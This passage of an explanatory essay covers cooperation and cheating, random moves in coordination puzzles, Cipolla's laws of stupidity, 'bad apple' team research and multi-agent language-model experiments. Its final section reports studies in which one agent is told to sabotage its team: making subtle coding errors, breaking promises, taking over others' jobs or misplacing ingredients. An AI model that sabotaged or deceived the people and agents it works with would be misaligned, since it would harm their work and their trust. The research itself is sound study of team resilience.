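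Biologists often compare this situation to two drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Suppose a clear road is worth 10 points to each driver and clearing it takes 4 points of effort. The pair gains 16 points in total whether one driver does all the shovelling or they share it. But if both drivers shovel and each wastes a point of effort by digging after the road is clear, they gain only 14, less than a pair in which one driver shirks.

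Cheats harm others by taking glucose that producers used energy to produce, but they can grow alone, so their standalone effect isn't negative. They also aren't harmful at the margin when nearly all the others are producers, because replacing a few producers with cheats then raises the final count. MacLean and colleagues doubt that the labels fit in that case, arguing that if more producers make everyone worse off, "it is hard to see invertase production as co-operation".

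Competition between the cells doesn't lead to the best mixture, either. Cheats outgrow producers when producers are common, and MacLean and colleagues estimated that the two kinds would balance at 38% to 46% producers, depending on how well they mixed. In the model, this balance supports a larger population than producers alone would, but a smaller one than the best mixture would. Meadows (2010) adds in *The Upside of Slackers* that it remains to be seen whether cheats help yeast in the wild.

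Cheats may also help cooperators to survive. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, modelled competing groups of cooperators and cheats. Cheats reproduce faster than cooperators. A group splits in two when it is full, and occasionally a group dies out. Groups with more cooperators are less likely to die out.

Suppose there are ten groups, all made up of cooperators. When one group dies, each has a one in ten chance of being that group, however strongly its members cooperate. Now add ten groups of cheats, and suppose that a cooperative group is only a fifth as likely to die as a group of cheats. Each cooperative group's chance of being the one that dies falls to one in sixty. In harsh conditions, where slow-growing cooperators would die out alone, adding groups of cheats can allow them to survive.

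This result depends on the assumption that groups compete to avoid a fixed number of deaths. When Babajanyan and colleagues made each group's survival independent of the others, the presence of cheats was no longer associated with better survival for cooperators. The model also shows only whether cooperators persist, not whether total welfare rises.

### Random moves in a colouring puzzle

People who each act sensibly can get stuck as a group, and one member's mistake may free them. *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives a small example. Six people each choose red or blue, and everyone wants a different colour from their neighbours. The two people in the middle are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours of their own.

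If both middle people are red and all four outer people are blue, the middle pair clash. But a middle person who switched to blue would clash with two neighbours instead of one, so nobody switches. Suppose an outer person then switches to red by mistake. The adjacent middle person now has two red neighbours and one blue one, and so turns blue. That middle person's other outer neighbour then turns red, which solves the puzzle.

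Starting from random colours, six people who only reduce their own clashes get stuck 24% of the time. If each person has a 20% chance of being someone who occasionally picks a colour at random, the group gets stuck about 6% of the time. In simulations of larger networks, though, random moves did harm when people had about 20 neighbours each. With 500 people and an average of two neighbours each, no amount of this randomness worked well. Jones and colleagues got better results by letting people choose at random only when they had a clash.

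Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tried this with 4,000 people. Groups of 20 had five minutes to solve a puzzle with three colours, and each player could see only their neighbours' colours. In some sessions, three of the 20 players were computer programs. The programs chose the colour least common among their neighbours, except that they picked at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time.

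*Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the paper's supplement, reports that groups without programs solved 67% of their sessions in time.

| Position of the programs | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Least connected | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Random | 45% | 55% | 50% |

With 10% random moves in the most connected positions, the median time also fell from 232 seconds to 103. Of the nine arrangements, only this one differed significantly from people alone, and seven solved a smaller share of puzzles. If the programs made no difference, the chance that at least one of nine independent comparisons would look this strong is about 13%. An overall test found differences between the arrangements (p = 0.024), so the benefit is probably real, but one experiment with 20 sessions per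 arrangement gives only a rough estimate of its size.

The programs' behaviour fits the explanation. In central positions, programs that never moved at random reduced clashes but prolonged deadlocks. Those with 30% random moves shortened deadlocks but caused more clashes. Only programs with 10% random moves both reduced clashes and shortened deadlocks, partly because the people around them also began to experiment more. But their neighbours were less satisfied with them than with the programs that never moved at random.

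A program's random move often does immediate harm, but these programs chose sensibly nine times out of ten. The experiment therefore shows that a few bad moves by mostly sensible actors can help, but it provides little evidence about actors who usually choose badly. The group could also partly filter out bad moves, because the other players could respond by reducing their clashes and the game ended as soon as they found a solution.

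Random moves help less where people can't get stuck. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) study the opposite task, in which everyone tries to agree on one colour. Two groups of three friends linked by a single friendship can get stuck on different colours, because everyone already agrees with most of their friends. But Jones and Winkeler prove that this kind of gridlock is impossible when everyone is friends with everyone else.

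The effect of randomness also depends on where it enters. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups of four people repeatedly estimated a temperature. Noise in their communication could weaken a mistaken consensus, but it could also lead the whole group to rely on one biased estimate as evidence.

### Good parts that combine into a loss

Shu and Wang reversed Parrondo's games by swapping the chances of winning and losing. Game A then wins 50.5% of the time. Game B wins 90.5% of the time when the capital is a multiple of three, and 25.5% of the time otherwise. A player makes money by playing either game alone, but loses about 1.6 euros over 100 turns by choosing between them at random. The swap reverses the sign of every figure in the earlier table without changing its size.

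Shu and Wang also examined all eight combinations of a winning or losing game A with winning or losing coins in game B. Four produced nothing surprising. Two were Parrondo's original games and their reversal. In the other two, the mixture won or lost as game A did, but did clearly better or worse than game A alone.

Reversals of either kind are rare in this family of games. Suppose game A is almost exactly fair, game B's two probabilities are picked at random, and the player mixes the games equally. In about 1.2% of cases game B loses alone but the mixture wins, and in another 1.2% game B wins alone but the mixture loses. The two figures are equal because swapping wins and losses turns every example of one kind into an example of the other. Interaction alone therefore gives no more reason to expect a gain from losing games than a loss from winning ones.

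## Testing whether harmful actors come to dominate a population

People often say that harmful actors have come to dominate a company, a country or an age. This claim can have at least three meanings, and a population may fit one without fitting the others.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

Harmful actors can be the majority, make the group's total effect negative, or become more common over time, and each can happen without the others. If 60% of a village's residents do nothing except drop a little litter while the other 40% run its farms and clinic, harmful residents are the majority but the total effect is positive. A single arsonist can make the total effect negative in a village where everybody else does good. A bad habit can spread from 1% to 5% of residents while most people remain harmless and the total effect stays positive.

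To find out when harmful residents make the total negative, let $s$ be their share of the population. Each takes $h$ actions a year, with an average loss of $L$, and everyone else takes $g$ actions a year, with an average gain of $G$. If the effects add up, the average effect per resident is

$$(1-s)\,gG-s\,hL,$$

which is negative when

$$s>\frac{gG}{gG+hL}.$$

If both kinds of people are equally active and losses are the same size as gains, this threshold is 50%. If a harmful action does nine times as much damage as a helpful one does good, the threshold is only 10%. Defences raise it, to about 18% if the other residents block half of the harmful actions.

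| | Being the majority | Making the total negative | Spreading over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Above one half | Above the threshold in the formula | Any starting share, as long as it rises |
| Harm per action | Irrelevant | More harm lowers the threshold | Matters only if it affects who survives or whom people copy |
| Activity | Irrelevant | More activity lowers the threshold | Can help, by giving others more to copy |
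| Persistence | Needed only to stay the majority | Needed only for a lasting loss | Essential |
| Weak defences | Irrelevant | Lower the threshold | Help, if others fail to exclude or reform harmful actors |

### Cipolla's claim about declining societies

Cipolla claims that rising and declining societies have the same share of stupid people, in his sense of the word, but differ in two ways. In a declining society, the other members allow stupid people to become more active. The rest of the population also gets worse. Among the powerful there are more bandits who destroy more than they take, and among everybody else there are more helpless people.

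An average gain could become a loss if stupid people act more often or if other people's actions become worse. Suppose 20% of people are stupid and lose 2 points per action, while the other 80% gain 1 point per action. If everyone acts once, the average effect per person is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. If the stupid people act three times each, the average is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. If everyone still acts once but half of the others begin to lose 0.5 points per action, the average is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. We therefore can't tell from a decline alone whether stupid people have become more active.

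Cipolla says that an "exhaustive analysis of historical cases" confirms the theory, but he doesn't name any. His claim that the share of stupid people is constant also lacks evidence, and nobody could check it, since he rules out any estimate of that share.

He argues that defences fail because stupid behaviour has no pattern. People can predict what a bandit wants and prepare for it, but a stupid person may attack for no reason and at any time. This is a good point about defences that rely on guessing motives, but guard rails and backup copies work equally well against malice and carelessness.

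### Simulations of a stupid majority

Cipolla's laws seem to conflict with natural selection. People who gain nothing from their actions, or lose by them, should do worse than people who look after themselves, and so become rarer. In *Testing Carlo Cipolla's Laws of Human Stupidity with Agent-Based Modeling*, Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira (2014) used a simulation to find assumptions under which stupid people could still become the majority.

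Each simulation started with 1,000 agents, each with 100 units of wealth, and ran for a million periods. In every period, one randomly chosen agent acted on another. The program drew each agent's gain or loss at random around the acting agent's own average position on the Cipolla diagram. Agents died when their wealth fell below zero and split in two when it rose above 200.

Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira tried three starting populations, three formulas for transferring wealth, and every combination of three options:

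- Agents could have defences that weakened the actions of bandits but not those of stupid people.
- The program could measure each gain or loss relative to what the agent receiving it usually gained from its own actions, which made stupid agents more resilient.
- The program could share out any net gain or loss among all the agents, so that total wealth stayed constant.

Eight of the 72 settings ended with a majority of stupid agents. Only one of those eight began with a neutral population, spread over the whole diagram, and it had all three options switched on. The extra resilience was critical to the survival of stupid agents.

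Stupid agents can become the majority in that one setting, but the result can't show that they make everyone poorer, because the program kept total wealth constant. If a stupid agent destroyed 10 units of somebody's wealth, the program spread 10 units across the whole population, including the agent who did the damage. Without redistribution, a population that mostly acts stupidly loses wealth and can die out, which may help explain why redistribution mattered so much. Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira say that this effect still needs an explanation.

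### Simulations of imitation

Kuperman and colleagues placed 100,000 players on a network in which each had eight neighbours. Players repeatedly dealt with all their neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had earned the most, unless they had earned more themselves. Each player's type fixed its effect on itself and on its partner. These are typical values from the ranges they used:

| Type | Effect on self | Effect on partner | Effect on the total |
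|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Bandit | +1.2 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Helpless | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Stupid | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If everyone deals with everyone else, all types receive the same average effect from their partners, so their earnings differ only through their effect on themselves. Bandits gain the most from their own actions, so they take over. Stupid players never earn the most, so nobody copies them. Every player has the same number of neighbours, so the population's total depends only on how many players there are of each type. Replacing an intelligent player with a permanently stupid one therefore lowers the total by 4 points per neighbour, unless other players change in response.

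On a network, intelligent players can survive in clusters. An intelligent player with eight intelligent neighbours earns 16 points. A bandit with eight intelligent neighbours earns 17.6, but a bandit with seven intelligent neighbours and one bandit neighbour earns 15.6. Bandits at the edge of a cluster therefore tend to earn less than the players in the middle of it, and the cluster can keep its size or grow.

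When stupid players could change type like everyone else, they soon died out. Yet starting with more of them generally led to more intelligent players and a higher average gain at the end, except on the most orderly networks. Kuperman and colleagues explain this as a shielding effect. An intelligent player may be tempted to copy a neighbouring bandit, but nobody is tempted to copy a stupid neighbour. Stupid players who stood between intelligent players and bandits therefore gave clusters of intelligent players time to form. Kuperman and colleagues measured the gain only after the population had settled, so it leaves out whatever the stupid players destroyed before they died out.

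When stupid players never changed, the shielding still occurred, but the average gain fell as their share rose. They caused losses throughout, and after a while they also kept intelligent players from spreading into areas held by bandits.

In another version, stupid players copied whichever neighbour did the most damage. They then survived without any rule that froze them in place, but they became less common even though the copying rule favoured them. Their final share was roughly the square of their starting share, so if half of the players were stupid at the start, about a quarter were at the end.

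In *The destructive effect of human stupidity* (Bárcenas, Kuperman and Kuperman, 2020), every player had the same chance of acting stupidly in any round, and nobody was permanently stupid. Most players became intelligent when this chance was low and bandits when it was high. The preprint put the change at a chance of about 35%. The published version gives no single critical value, but reports that half of the players are intelligent when the chance is about 27% on the most orderly networks and 43% on the most disordered ones.

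Banditry spread in this model, while the chance of stupid behaviour was fixed. The spread of banditry can turn the total from positive to negative. With the values in the table and a 35% chance of stupid behaviour, a population of otherwise intelligent players averages 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 2 = +0.6 per neighbour. If those players all become bandits, the average is 0.65 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.57. This fits Cipolla's suggestion that decline depends partly on what happens to the people who aren't stupid. The 35% depends on the chosen payoffs and copying rule, so it isn't an estimate for any real society.

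### How to test a real group

A sound test needs many similar groups and a definition of "harmful" that doesn't depend on how those groups later perform. The experimenter then randomly chooses how many harmful members each group gets, from none to all four in a group of four. Without random assignment, harmful people may end up in groups that were already in trouble.

The experimenter should also leave one place empty in some groups to measure a bad worker's marginal effect. Replacing a good worker with a bad one measures only the difference between the two. A lazy colleague who does a tenth of the normal work leaves a team worse off than a better colleague would, but perhaps still better off than if the place were empty.

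The outcome should be the group's total effect, including costs and any losses to outsiders. To check for an interaction between two members, A and B, the experimenter needs groups with neither, with A alone, with B alone and with both. The interaction is

$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing).$$

For the two halves of the footbridge, this is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5. If it is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects.

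Nearly all of this is hard to study by only observing existing teams. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, point out that individual ability is hard to measure, that many other things affect a team, and that people change jobs often. Organisations also tend to stop failing projects early, so most of the projects left to study are successful. If bad members cause some teams to fail, those teams may never appear in the data, and the harm will look smaller than it was.

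Other biases exaggerate the harm. Fanatical Futurist's *study finds that one bad apple can destroy your entire team* (2025) describes research by Chapman and Meuter on student projects. They counted a student as a "bad apple" if teammates rated that student at least 20% below the team average. In teams without a bad apple, 21.3% of students earned an A, compared with 10.0% in teams with one. The two kinds of team had similar average grades beforehand, so a difference in general ability is a less likely explanation. But a project that is going badly can also cause quarrels and low ratings, so a student may have counted as a bad apple because the team was doing poorly.

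### "Bad apples" in human teams

The organisational researcher Will Felps did the best-known work on this subject. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) reviewed earlier research on people who persistently withhold effort, spread a bad mood or treat teammates badly. The main evidence was that a team's worst score on certain personality traits often predicts its results. In a study of 51 manufacturing teams, for example, the lowest conscientiousness score had a correlation of 0.34 with team performance, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance between teams. Felps and colleagues considered this kind of evidence inadequate because a personality score doesn't show what the person did.

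One of the reviewed experiments allows a rough check for interactions. Groups of four socially calm people produced an average of 85.5 ideas, and groups of four socially anxious people produced 45.8. If individual effects simply added up, groups with two of each would have produced about 66. They produced 53.2, so the first two anxious members lowered the total much more than the next two did.

The review excludes people who try hard but lack ability. Felps and colleagues expected such people's effects to be additive, and noted that teammates tend to sympathise with them and make up for their mistakes. Research on bad apples is therefore mostly about effort and manners, and provides little evidence about the poor judges in step 2 of the five-step argument.

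Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple* describes a later experiment by Felps in which groups of four students had 45 minutes to make basic management decisions, and each member of the best team would win $100. In some groups the fourth "student" was an actor who played a pessimist, a jerk or a slacker. Coyle (2017), in *The Remedy for Bad Apples*, says that there were 40 groups and that the actor lowered performance by 30% to 40% in all but one, whichever role he played. The radio programme This American Life, which interviewed Felps, reports that the other members also began to behave like the actor within the 45 minutes.

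The 2006 review does not report the experiment behind the 30% to 40% figure, though people sometimes cite it as the source. A grant summary from the National Science Foundation (2007) lists the study with actors as still to come. The figure is hard to assess because the popular accounts omit the scoring method and the variation between groups.

If the loss of 30% to 40% is right, including the actor may have been worse than having one fewer member. A four-person team whose output is proportional to its size would lose 25% if one member left, so the larger loss suggests that the actor also made the other three less productive. But output on a decision task may not be proportional to team size, and a comparison with three-person teams would be a better test.

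Bradley (2008), in *The bad apple spoils the bunch*, ran a separate experiment in which a trained participant behaved either disagreeably or normally. Bradley also varied how much team members depended on one another for information, goals and rewards. The disagreeable teammate worsened the team's mood, which in turn harmed its teamwork and performance. Members who depended more on one another had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. Contrary to Bradley's prediction, their teams worked together better than teams whose members depended less on one another.

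Other experiments use public-goods games, in which players choose how much money to put into a shared fund. *The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two studies, with 96 and 84 participants, that aimed to replicate earlier findings. The first varied what participants learned about one uncooperative player but held the group's total contributions constant, so any effect would come from that player's behaviour and not from a smaller fund. The uncooperative player reduced cooperation both among people who usually favour themselves and among people who usually favour the group.

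Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, varied the number of uncooperative members ("bad apples") in a group, which most of this research doesn't do. When there were only a few, the threat of exclusion was enough to stop the others from copying them. When bad apples were numerous, such as a majority, the threat no longer worked. The harm per bad apple therefore depends on how many there are, so we can't find the effect of a majority by multiplying the effect of one.

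### AI teams with a faulty member

AI agents, which are language models that act on their own, make some of these tests much easier because experimenters can replace one member of a group, keep the others identical and repeat the task as often as they like. The results may not carry over to people, but they show how much one bad member affects groups arranged in different ways.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six team designs with one faulty agent in each, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts. On a 100-point scale, the average score fell by 23.7 points in teams that passed work along a line, 10.5 in teams of equals and 5.5 in teams where a senior agent compared several answers. Scores fell most for writing code, by 22.6 points, and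 least for translation, by 4.7.

Without a faulty member, these teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent. A faulty member lowered their average score by about 9 or 12 points, depending on how Huang and colleagues introduced the errors, which left the teams below a single agent. Checking the agents' work helped a great deal. In one three-agent coding team, a faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector, the score rose to 75.0.

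Some deliberate errors even improved the results. In one example, an agent had written a faulty program, and the experimenters inserted a second, more obvious mistake. When a teammate noticed it and asked for a correction, the first agent fixed both. The improvements came mostly from errors the experimenters inserted into messages, and rarely from agents told to make subtle mistakes. An obvious mistake can make people check work they would otherwise have trusted, while a well-hidden one does harm without prompting that check.

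In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), one saboteur did very little damage. The teams ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and one member was given the worst possible ranking of the items and told to ruin the result. The other members mostly overcame the sabotage by compromising. The same habit of compromise made the teams bad at using a real expert's knowledge.

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested teams that had no time to stop and discuss. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, had three minutes to cook and serve as many soups as possible in a video game. In most conditions, one of them was a saboteur that misbehaved about 30% of the time. In all 720 games, the researchers told the other agents to point out bottlenecks, and in half they also told them to identify who was responsible.

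| Saboteur | Soups, ordinary instructions | Soups, instructions to find the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Promises one thing and does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over other agents' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Looking for a culprit helped against the most damaging saboteur but reduced a healthy team's output by 3 soups, or 37.5%. The agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. If the only possible saboteur were the one that misplaced ingredients, looking for a culprit would add 2.1 soups when that saboteur was present and lose 3.0 when it was absent. It would therefore raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams had such a saboteur.

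A team can identify a saboteur and still fail to defend against it because nobody understands the damage. Teams named each type of saboteur in at least 88% of games, but they recovered better when the same message also described what had gone wrong. Their messages did both in 61% of games against the agent that broke its promises, but in only 31% against the agent that misplaced ingredients, whose effects appeared several steps later.

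Xu and colleagues studied weak members instead of malicious ones, which is closer to the original argument about poor judges. Five agents with different jobs had to program the video game Snake. When all five used a strong model, Qwen Plus, they completed the whole task, while the best single model completed 95% of it. Xu and colleagues then gave some jobs to a weaker model. A weak engineer caused complete failure. A weak tester lowered the quality but made the team cheaper to run, because it asked the engineer for fewer corrections.

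When a group had several weak members, its performance as a fraction of normal was close to the product of the fractions each would have produced alone. For example, if two weak members would each reduce performance to 80% of normal, together they would reduce it to 64%, whereas adding their losses would give 60%. Under this rule, each additional weak member removes a share of what is left, so performance can approach zero but never become negative.

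That lower limit also comes from how the task is scored. A team can't complete less than none of a game or serve fewer than zero soups, so these tests can't show that a group is worse than no group unless they also count costs. Xu and colleagues recorded how much text the agents produced, which is what users pay for. The weakest teams achieved nothing but gave up early. Teams just below the ability needed for the task also achieved nothing, but wrote a lot of useless code first. If we subtract the cost, the slightly more capable teams did more net harm because they wrote more.

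### AI agents that share scarce resources

A group can also waste a resource when none of its members is faulty. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven very small language models compete for a resource that had room for one to six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and the system overloaded if too many tried.

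Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, agents chose independently at random. Later ones added learning, a mixture of different models, and finally the ability to form groups, which Johnson calls tribes. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded least. When there was more room, the most sophisticated populations did best and hardly ever overloaded. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

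The comparison with the simplest population is unfair, though. Johnson set its agents to try with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which is the rate that would fill the resource exactly on average. The other agents knew neither number, although the program used the capacity when it turned their forecasts into decisions. To see how much this matters, we can compare two equally mindless populations of seven. One uses Johnson's rate, and the other tosses a fair coin:

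| Places available | Overloads at Johnson's rate | Overloads with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The ranking of the two populations reverses between three and four, as it does in Johnson's populations. A crossover near one half would therefore appear whenever about half of the agents try in each round, regardless of their intelligence. Overload is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a population that never tried to use the resource would never overload it.

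Johnson's result about tribes is more convincing because the two populations compared differed only in whether agents could form tribes. When the resource was scarce, tribes reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which kept all seven from trying to use the resource at once. When the resource was plentiful, the same division made overloads slightly more common.

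Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured completed work instead. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had broken down and then recovered, but the official status report was out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In one part of the experiment, nine jobs remained for the final round, when A could complete six and B could complete two. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of jobs completed is

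$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2).$$

Ezaki and colleagues showed some groups a correct record of a successful job at A. The record led more agents to use the recovered server, and fewer missed the deadline. But in all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that saw the record and knew that A's recovery would last, all nine agents chose A, leaving B unused. Each group completed six jobs when eight were possible.

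None of these agents was harmful at the margin, because A would still have completed six jobs if one of the nine had dropped out. The waste arose because they all made the same choice. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues found that giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests between the servers and increased the number of completed jobs. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as when they all saw the same number, so the gain came because they no longer all made the same choice at the same time.

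Unequal power can cause a lasting loss. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents took money from a shared pool that started at $120 and collapsed if it fell below $12. Agents with equal power kept it nearly full over 12 rounds. When some agents had power over others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often. This gives some support to Cipolla's remark that power increases the damage a person can do, although the experiment varied the group's whole structure, not just the power of its worst member.

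Groups can also decline to use a defence they have. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose and vote on laws, which they wrote as short computer programs. The laws could fine agents for taking too many fish or remove an agent from the group. In one version, fishing could not support all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.
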